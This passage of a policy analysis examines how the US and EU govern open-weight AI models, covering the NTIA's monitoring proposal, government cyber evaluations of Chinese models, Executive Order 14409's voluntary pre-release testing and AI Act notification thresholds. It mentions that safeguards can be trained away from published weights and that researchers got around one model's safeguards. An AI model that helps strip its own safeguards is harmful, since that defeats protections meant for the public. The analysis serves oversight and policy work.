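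This method stops the government from restricting a model for dangers that would exist without it. Its weakness is that if closed models become more dangerous, an equally dangerous open-weight model will seem to add no risk. The NTIA anticipated this and warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and abusive images

Open weights could help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, since they are easy to obtain, train further on specialised data and pass on without the developer's knowledge. But the NTIA found that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with this than the internet did. Information may also not be the main obstacle, because a person needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill too. The agency worried more about future models, especially those trained on confidential data, and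 about biological design tools, which can produce information that no one has published.

The evidence on cyberattacks was just as inconclusive. An attacker could adapt an open-weight model to write malware or find weaknesses in software for far less than it costs to train one from scratch. However, attackers could already download free tools such as Metasploit, and some might see no reason to change their methods. The NTIA thought the largest near-term increase might be in phishing and other ways of deceiving people.

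The clearest harm involved sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented. A company that runs a closed image model can block requests for them, but someone with a model's weights can train it further on a set of images and then generate as many new ones as they like. For these images, the NTIA concluded that open models did increase the risk, compared with both closed models and older technology.

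That finding did little to support restrictions on dual-use foundation models, because the models responsible were too small to qualify. One of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, while the NTIA put the minimum at 10 billion.

The agency also considered that rival countries could use American weights for military research and avoid some of the cost of training their own models. This could undermine US controls on chip exports, which aim to make such training harder. But the NTIA could not say how much open weights would help these countries. OpenAI told it that hackers linked to foreign governments had been using ChatGPT, a closed product, so keeping weights private would not have stopped them from using American AI.

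### The benefits it weighed against them

Much of the benefit of open weights goes to people who cannot afford to train a large model. Meta expected to have 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had only hundreds. With published weights, a university can look for flaws in a model it could not have built and test ways to fix them. Outside auditors can check a company's claims about its model's safety. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company.

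Some of the benefits offset the dangers. A model that can help an attacker find a weakness in software can also help the software's owner find and repair it first. Security researchers have already adapted open models to detect cyberattacks.

The NTIA was more cautious about competition. It thought open weights would help start-ups that build products on a model, but would do little to challenge the few companies that can afford to train the largest models. Many open models could even make the market look more competitive than it is. The agency could not say whether the marginal risks exceeded the marginal benefits, either overall or within the areas it examined.

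### The options

The NTIA compared three policies.

| Policy | Main argument for it | Main arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict publication, for example through bans, export controls or licences | It could keep dangerous models from criminals and rival states | It would slow research and could push investment abroad, and the risk would remain if foreign developers published similar models |
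| Monitor the risks and prepare to act | It keeps the benefits while officials build up knowledge and staff | It costs public money, burdens companies and could expose their secrets |
| Accept or promote openness | It puts the least regulatory burden on developers | It leaves officials less able to understand new dangers or reduce them |

Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software.

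The NTIA advised monitoring open weights and not restricting them "at this time". It said the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. In its response, Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, highlighted the finding that the evidence did not justify restrictions. In the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024), Prem Trivedi welcomed the NTIA's recognition of open models' benefits to research, competition and public safety.

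### Collect, evaluate, act

Under the NTIA's procedure, officials would first collect evidence. They would list specific risks and choose indicators for each, with a threshold for each indicator and some possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as how well a model can act on the outside world, or social, such as how many people use it. Leading indicators, which predict what open-weight models will be able to do, would be the most valuable.

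The main leading indicator is what closed models can do, because open-weight models tend to catch up within months or years. The NTIA calls this delay the "policymaking runway". If a closed model can first do something dangerous in January and an open-weight model can do the same in September, the government has eight months to decide what to do. After September it may be impossible to remove that ability from the models people can download.

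To monitor open weights, officials would need a lot of information, including test results and audits from developers of both closed and open-weight models, and data from the platforms that distribute them. The NTIA also wanted independent researchers to have access to some closed models. It advised the government to encourage audits and, where the law allowed, require them. It also wanted officials to decide which models should undergo testing before their developers publish the weights.

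In the second step, officials would compare the evidence with the thresholds. They could use parameter count or training compute to pick models for closer study, but the NTIA considered these measures too crude to rely on alone. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat its older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several tests. The work would require machine-learning specialists, social scientists, lawyers and policy analysts. The NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

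The third step is to act if the marginal risks substantially outweigh the benefits. The government could prevent developers from publishing certain weights, or allow the public to use those models only through a service the developer controls. It could also leave the models alone and make the harm less likely by other means, such as restricting laboratory materials or improving filters for phishing emails.

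### An example of the procedure

The NTIA's appendix applies the procedure to the risk that one person uses a model to make a weapon. It has two indicators: how much education the person would need in order to succeed with the model's help, and how easily they could get the materials. Each combination has its own responses, shown here by letter:

- **M**: restrict certain classes of models, both open and closed
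- **S**: restrict the supply of materials
- **F**: add security controls when customers fine-tune closed models on certain kinds of data.

| Where the person can get the materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or specialised bachelor's degree | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | M, S or F | M, S or F | M, S or F | S or F |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | M, S or F | M, S or F | M or S | S |
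| Specialist supplier, light regulation | M, S or F | M, S or F | M or S | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | M | M | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Suppose that at first only someone with a doctorate could make the weapon, using lightly regulated materials. The government would do nothing. Then tests show that a new closed model could help someone with a master's degree make it. Officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials, ideally before an open-weight model became equally helpful.

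The NTIA meant the grid to illustrate the method and did not recommend these thresholds. Still, restricting models is a possible response in 11 of the 16 combinations, which suggests that the agency did not oppose restrictions on principle.

### What the government did with the advice

The government does not appear to have set up the programme the NTIA proposed. It has not published a list of risks with indicators and thresholds, which was central to the proposal. Less than six months after the report came out, Trump revoked the order that had commissioned it.

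The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, describes the choice between an open and a closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer" and calls on the government to support open models. Some of its reasons are the same as the NTIA's, such as the needs of researchers and of organisations with sensitive data. But the plan puts more weight on competition with other countries. It argues that open models could become global standards, so the leading ones should be American and founded on American values. The plan is closer to the NTIA's option of promoting openness than to the monitoring the NTIA recommended.

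The AI Action Plan also recommends that federal agencies work with researchers to increase AI evaluation, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. Much of this work has gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute.

### Tests of open-weight models

CAISI's tests are the closest thing to the monitoring that the NTIA proposed. The first, in September 2025, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST reported that these models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the Action Plan for the evaluation and used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation therefore served to promote American models as well as to look for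 risks.

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's and still behind the leading American models. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about eight months behind the best American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

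The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of an American model released about six months earlier. Its ability to carry out cyberattacks matched that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

CAISI also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of 10 separate tasks that involved turning a known software weakness into a working attack and included no statement of bad intent. CAISI did not test copies with the safeguards removed, so the results only show how easily someone could misuse the model by typing requests. An attacker who runs and alters their own copy could get more out of it.

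In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. They had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the model started with access to the network and nobody was defending it. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

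Two years earlier, the NTIA had been unsure whether open-weight models added much to the danger of cyberattacks. Kimi K3's result is better evidence that they might, although four closed models had already completed the same simulation. The institutes switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability, but customers normally use them with the safeguards on. An attacker may therefore get more practical help from a weaker open-weight model than from a stronger closed one, and comparing ability alone would underestimate the marginal risk of open weights.

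These evaluations cover part of the NTIA's procedure by collecting evidence and measuring how far open-weight models are behind. But all of these models are Chinese, and the NTIA wanted to monitor American ones as well. CAISI also has not said what result would lead the government to act.

### Does monitoring come too late?

The most serious objection to the NTIA's advice is that officials cannot withdraw a published model once they find a danger in it. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that includes AI companies and research groups, added in its comment that it is hard to monitor what happens after a release. The NTIA acknowledged that the evidence for a restriction might appear only after a model with the dangerous ability had been released.

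The NTIA proposed watching closed models and using the time before open-weight models catch up. By CAISI's figures, that delay was four to eight months in 2026, which is very little time for a government. BIS had not finished its reporting rule 131 days after proposing it, even though the rule covered only reporting by companies. A restriction on publishing weights would be more controversial and could face a First Amendment challenge.

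The government would therefore need the legal power to restrict weights before it had a reason to use that power. The NTIA mentioned export-control law and new legislation as possible sources, but did not examine either in detail. This was the weakest part of its plan, because a threshold is of little use if officials seek legal authority only after a model crosses it.

Restricting open weights would have denied researchers access to models for a benefit that nobody could demonstrate. A US-only ban would also not have affected the Chinese models that CAISI later tested. The NTIA added that prohibiting publication would cut off some of the evidence officials needed, since outsiders learn about these models by studying their weights.

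That last argument works for moderate dangers, but not for a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe. The government could not safely allow its release to find out whether it would, because a release cannot be undone the way a restriction can. The NTIA's advice was reasonable in July 2024, when no model gave more help with weapons than the internet did. The advice becomes harder to defend as models improve if the government does not build the monitoring system it depended on.

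### What officials can test before release

Officials can test a model before its release only if the developer gives them access or tells them enough about it. Otherwise they have to wait until the model is released, as happened with GLM-5.2. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face after Z.ai had published them. It dated its report 8 July, about three weeks after the release, and anyone else could have downloaded the model in the meantime.

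Officials had a short time to act on Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot offered the model as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, but described them as preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of their tests. AISI planned to wait until the weights were public before putting Kimi K3 through the same tests as other open-weight models.

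If a developer publishes the weights on the first day, officials do not even get those few days. They can still look for warnings in closed models, and a customer's account is enough to test what the public can do with one. But to see everything the model can do, officials need a version with fewer safeguards, which normally only the developer can provide.

The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 could have supplied some of this information, and the NTIA's advice made most sense alongside such a duty. After the duty ended, American officials had to rely on what companies chose to share, and they had even less influence over developers in China.

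## What does Executive Order 14409 ask of developers now?

Executive Order 14409 invites developers to let the government test models with strong cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other selected organisations receive them. Developers can decline, and those that do are not required to tell the government that their models exist, so the order did not replace the reporting duty that Trump revoked in 2025.

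### The benchmarks and the threshold

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the scheme. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to design a voluntary framework for working with developers and to develop classified benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models' cyber capabilities.

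Keeping the benchmarks secret stops developers from training a model on the tasks. It also hides from foreign governments which kinds of attack worry American officials most. But it prevents developers from running the tests themselves, and the order tells agencies to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, but does not need their agreement. The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as making the NSA director responsible for both setting and applying the threshold, which is probably right, since the order names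 nobody else.

Only cyber capabilities determine whether the order covers a model, so one that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The order does not mention training compute, and it does not define covered models as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, although the Center for American Progress describes them that way.

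The order also does not specify whether the NSA may designate a model that its developer has not submitted. If the model were already on sale, officials could test it as ordinary customers. A designation would still not oblige the developer to do anything.

### Three things a developer may do

Under the framework, developers can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model
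- give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The first step is necessary because the threshold is secret. A developer may suspect that its model is above the threshold, but only the government can confirm it. Officials will normally need to test the model or see detailed results to do so, and the order sets no time limit for this. The 30 days apply only to models already covered, so the government could spend two weeks classifying a model and then test it for another 30 days, unless the framework combines the two periods.

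During the second step, the government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and guard against hackers and disloyal employees. But the order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. If an official leaked a model, its developer would have to rely on a separate agreement with the government or on another law.

The third step gives the government some influence over who receives a model first. Under another part of the order, CISA should help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order doesn't specify who decides when a developer and the government disagree about a partner.

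The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing fixes. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

### Thirty days before what?

The order's period for government review lasts at most 30 days and ends when the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners. A developer could offer a week and still be within the order's terms. The public may get the model much later than the trusted partners do, although people often describe the order as providing for a month of review before public release. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that the government would vet models "for up to a month before their public release".

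Two companies could both take part and follow very different schedules:

| Event | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| The government gets access | 1 September | 1 September |
| Trusted partners get access | 1 October | 11 September |
| The public gets access | 1 December | 12 September |
| Time from government access to public release | 91 days | 11 days |

The order sets no minimum length for the government's tests and requires no gap between the partners' access and the public's, so very different schedules fit it. Company A might give the government the full 30 days and its partners another two months before public release. Company B might give the government ten days and release the model publicly the day after its partners receive it.

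If a company planned to release a model to everyone on the same day, it would have no partner release to count back from. Counting back from the public release instead would make sense, but the order does not require it.

The order also doesn't set out what happens if officials find something alarming on the 29th day. They could ask the developer to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to require it.

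### What the clause on licensing rules out

Section 3 ends with a clause disclaiming any licensing power, so an official could not rely on the order to block a company that had refused to submit its model.

The clause limits only what section 3 authorises. Another part of the order preserves agencies' powers under existing laws, including any power to require a licence.

In June, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's actions "a stark contradiction" of the clause. That is a fair criticism of the policy, since the administration had promised a voluntary scheme and then required a licence. Legally, though, the controls did not breach the order, because the Commerce Department based them on export law.

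### From 90 days to 30

The order was a response to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. The announcement raised fears that hackers could use such a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic claims that a later version, Mythos 5, is better at this than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, says the company had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order, which would mean the work began around 21 April, soon after the announcement.

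A draft that the White House circulated in May allowed much more time for testing. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that companies would share a model for up to 90 days before release, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at least 90 days. Axios is probably right, because the signed order also uses "up to".

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing a few hours beforehand. According to CyberScoop, he said he disliked parts of the order and was concerned about competition with China. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks were among those who had objected, and that OpenAI supported the draft. According to Gizmodo, Trump's ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders urged him to sign and called for more oversight of advanced models.

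The signed order cut the period to 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) describes the signed order as lighter than the draft. An article reposted by the University of Georgia, *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, reports that Trump approved it once he felt enough of the industry supported a 30-day window.

Axios reported uncertainty about whether, under the draft, companies that gave the US government early access could also share their models with allied countries for testing. In October, Conner still listed this among the open questions about the framework.

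### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents.

The White House is keeping more secret than the order requires. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The White House could presumably publish the rules for submitting a model, the protections for developers and the method of choosing partners without revealing how officials test models for hacking skills.

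The White House had not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner wrote about it, and does not appear to have done so by early December. It also does not appear to have named any companies that have joined or any models they have submitted. Companies may have joined privately, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that nobody is taking part.

Public statements by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that both are willing to cooperate. In June, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. This promise goes beyond the order because it isn't limited to cyber capabilities and it includes the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI said the same month that it had shown the government what its GPT-5.6 models could do before launching them. Both statements came before the framework existed,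 so they don't confirm that either company has joined it.

### The case for a voluntary scheme

A voluntary scheme is quick to set up. The agencies finished this one in two months, but the Commerce Department never completed its rule for mandatory reports under the previous order. A fixed rule about cyber capabilities could be out of date within months, while the NSA can raise or lower the threshold as models improve, without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments.

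Industry support also has practical value. Axios reported that technology companies broadly supported government testing of models. A company that trusts the process is more likely to provide a version of its model with fewer safeguards, along with engineers who can explain it. Officials can learn much more from this help than from the minimum a law requires.

The Congressional Research Service adds that early access may help agencies discover weaknesses or likely forms of abuse sooner. It also warns that the scheme will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

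### Secret criteria

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that the order has created an approval system whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. It says the administration could not tell a company what standards would make officials comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. That criticism dates from 26 June, before the agencies had finished the framework. They may have settled on standards since then, but outsiders can't check.

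Secrecy also favours established companies. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework. They could start preparing in the summer for the government's tests and security requirements. A smaller developer that had not seen the draft might not find out what officials wanted until it was ready to release its model.

A different problem, according to the Federation of American Scientists, is that nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake if the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The organisation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on the developers for money. However, the check would take time, and officials may have only 30 days.

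The organisation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. This would be easier, because a list of qualifications would reveal nothing about the benchmarks. The criteria might require a partner to operate critical infrastructure and meet a security standard. At present, a utility company that wants early access cannot find out how to qualify.

Without public criteria, the government could also favour its allies, and the public might never find out. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and the order's stated purpose for choosing partners is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

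### How voluntary is it?

The government's treatment of Anthropic in June gave other developers a strong reason to cooperate. The Commerce Department imposed the export controls after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown says the department relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department also relied on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers the risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm calls this approach novel, partly because the department had previously advised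 that remote access to software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive.

Two weeks after the suspension, OpenAI changed its plan to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June and, at the government's request, released the models only to a small group of partners. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The public therefore waited at least 12 days longer than OpenAI had planned. The order sets no waiting period between partners' access and the public's, which is when this delay occurred.

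OpenAI was legally free to refuse, as far as is publicly known, but it had just seen a competitor lose the use of its two newest models overnight. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the review of Fable 5 as work to "analyze and approve" it. A developer could reasonably conclude that the government expected to approve the next model too.

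These events support the critics' claim that companies were under pressure in June. They are weaker evidence about the finished framework, because both took place before August. OpenAI described its limited release as a short-term step while it helped the administration develop "a repeatable process". If companies now know how long a review lasts and what officials will test, the framework may have made the government's behaviour more predictable. Publishing the framework would be the easiest way to show this.

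Some of the critics accept government control but want it to be governed by law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress likewise wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to court review. Such a law would give the government more formal power than the order does, but it would also let companies challenge how officials used that power.

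### Other ways officials learn about a model

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, also tests models before release under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to California Insider. The agreements do not depend on the NSA's threshold, so they can give officials access to models the order does not cover. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The agreements share the order's basic weakness, because CAISI can test a model only if its developer agrees.

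State laws rely more on publication than on early notice to officials. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they release it. Since a developer can wait until launch day, the report may give the authorities no warning. The largest developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries could cover unreleased models. New York's RAISE Act will introduce similar rules on 1 January 2027.

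The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 does not appear to require them to notify the government. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers as internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee that reviews the audit reports. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed on dates for putting these controls in place. None of the dates the article lists is a deadline for telling officials about a model before its release.

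## How do these rules apply when a developer publishes the weights?

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission about a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whether it publishes the weights or keeps them private. In the US, the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 also covered both cases. The review framework under Executive Order 14409 reportedly leaves out open-weight models made by American companies.

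### The open-source exemption

The AI Act does treat open-source models more lightly in some ways. If a model qualifies, the European Commission says in its guidelines that the provider does not have to:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities
- write documentation for companies that build the model into their own products
- appoint an authorised representative, if the provider is outside the EU.

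The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, because people can learn little about the training data from the weights.

The AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which are the only models that require notification. An open-weight developer that expects to pass 10^25 FLOP therefore has the same two weeks to notify as any other provider, and must also meet the documentation duties that developers of smaller open-source models are exempt from.

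The Act exempts open-source models mainly because they help research and because publishing a model already provides much of the transparency that the required documentation would, but neither reason makes a dangerous model safer. The European Commission says in its questions and answers that the provider may need to assess and reduce systemic risks before publishing the weights, because the duties on systemic risk are harder to carry out afterward.

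Under the guidelines, a developer also cannot take any model out of the systemic-risk class by promising good safeguards. That argument would be especially weak for a model with published weights, because anyone can remove its safeguards with further training.

The exemption can also end after publication. If the Commission designates an open-source model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the provider takes on all the duties when the Commission notifies it. The provider can then start reporting serious incidents, but it can no longer fix a problem before anyone downloads the model.

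### Which licences qualify

Many open-weight models are not open source under the Act. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission gives these examples of what a licence may and may not contain:

| Compatible with the exemption | Not compatible |
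|---|---|
| Crediting the developer | Research or non-commercial use only |
| Sharing modified versions on the same or comparable terms | A ban on redistributing the model |
| Proportionate limits on uses that seriously threaten safety, security or rights | An extra licence for companies with many users |
| Checking users' identity for security, without unfair discrimination | A separate licence for certain commercial uses |

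Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required any company that already had more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Very few companies are that large, but a condition of this kind is enough to disqualify a model from the exemption.

The developer also must not charge for the model, even indirectly. For example, it cannot make users buy technical support to get access, or collect their personal data in return for the model, unless the data is used only for security. It can sell optional services, such as a premium version with extra tools, as long as the model stays free and usable without them.

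### Why large open-weight models can stay below the line

Many recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts, so only their active parameters count towards training compute. Mistral Large 4, for example, has 49 billion active parameters. The number of training tokens it would need to reach the threshold is:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

A dense model with 405 billion parameters would get there with only 4.1 trillion tokens.

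The table gives the training compute of some well-known open-weight models. Meta published the figure for Llama 3.1. The others are estimates, calculated as 6 × active parameters × training tokens from numbers the developers published.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Above 10^25** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25, published |
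| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25, estimate |
| **Below 10^25** | | | | |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24, estimate |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24, estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24, estimate |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24, estimate |

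The two models above the line are older, dense models that Meta and Nvidia released before August 2025. If the models were on the EU market by then, the companies have until August 2027 to notify the Commission.

All four models below the line are mixtures of experts. Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would wrongly put it above the line, at 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The estimates are probably lower than the figures that count under the Act, because they cover only the main training run and leave out later training and the generation of private synthetic data. GLM-5, estimated at 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would need almost half as much compute again to reach the threshold. That is a lot, but developers now use much more compute after pre-training than they used to, so outsiders cannot be sure that the model stayed below the threshold.

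### Who notifies after someone modifies a model

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further. The original developer does not have to count that training or notify the Commission about it, because the developer did not do the training and may not know it happened. The company that modifies the model may become the provider of the new version instead.

The European Commission says that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model. If the original model had systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission about the modified model and assess and reduce its risks.

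Suppose two companies download Llama 3.1 405B and train all its parameters further. A third of the compute used to train the original model is about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP.

- The first company trains it on 10 billion tokens of medical text. This takes 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.06% of the original, so the company does not have to notify the Commission.
- The second trains it on 6 trillion tokens in several languages. This takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38% of the original, so the company becomes a provider and must notify the Commission.

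A company may not know how much compute went into the model it downloaded. If it cannot reasonably find out or estimate the amount, the guidelines replace the usual test with a fixed amount of compute.

| What the company knows | It becomes a provider if it uses more than |
|---|---|
| The original training compute | A third of that amount |
| Only that the model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
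| Only that it is another general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The last figure is low, allowing only about 110 billion tokens of further training for a model with 49 billion active parameters. If the company knew that the original developer had used 30 trillion tokens, it could use up to 10 trillion. Developers that publish their training compute therefore make it easier for others to build on their models.

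Under the one-third test, a model that starts just below the threshold can also cross it without anyone having to notify the Commission. That model with 49 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens took 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer does not have to notify. If another company trains it on 8 trillion more tokens, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25. But the company has added only 27% of the original compute, so it does not count as a provider, and neither company has to notify. The original developer would have had to notify if it had done the extra training itself.

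If the second company uses 12 trillion tokens, it adds 40% to the original compute and becomes a provider. A provider must count the compute behind any weights it starts from, so the company's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and it must notify, which closes the gap. The Commission could also deal with the gap case by case, because the one-third test is only indicative and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

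The European Commission says few modifications are likely to meet the compute threshold at present. The rule works for companies that substantially retrain a model, but it will rarely apply to someone who trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Even 100 million tokens of such training on Llama 3.1 405B would take less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. The original developer has to consider the risk of such changes before it publishes the weights, because nobody will have to notify the Commission about the altered copy.

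### Developers outside the EU

A developer in China or the US can place a model on the EU market by posting its weights online. The European Commission's example is the first upload of a model to a public repository from which people in the EU can download it. In this case, the provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository.

The Act can apply to a free model, but only if the developer supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services would probably meet this condition. A hobbyist who posts a model without a business purpose could argue more convincingly that the Act doesn't apply, though hobbyists rarely train models with 10^25 FLOP.

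A foreign developer needs its authorised representative in the EU before it publishes the weights, unless the open-source exemption applies.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can avoid becoming a provider by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use, including in products that other companies make from it. If a European company then builds a chatbot on the model and offers it in the EU, that company should be considered the model's provider. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a small start-up could have to notify the Commission and assess the systemic risks of a model it did not train.

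A partial exclusion may not be enough. Meta's terms for Llama 4 do not give companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models directly, but they let people in the EU use products that contain them, so the terms probably fall short of the clear exclusion that the guidelines require.

### If a foreign provider does not cooperate

The European Commission has the same powers over a foreign provider as over a European one. The Commission says in its guidelines that it may fine a provider for failing to notify it, which supports the broad reading of the Act's article on fines.

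Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission also sent its first requests for information to Chinese companies. Their replies suggest that at least some Chinese developers are willing to deal with the AI Office, though it is unclear whether these companies publish their weights. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined the informal talks. Open-source developers must publish that summary too.

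If a developer refuses to answer the AI Office's questions, the office can still download the weights and test the model itself. But it would not get the training records, the developer's own test results or any unreleased version. A fine may be hard to collect from a company with no staff, customers or money in the EU.

The Commission could also ask the developer to withdraw the model, but the developer could delete only its own upload, not the copies other people have downloaded. A developer with paying customers in Europe has more reason to cooperate because it could lose their business.

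### What Executive Order 14110 asked about weights

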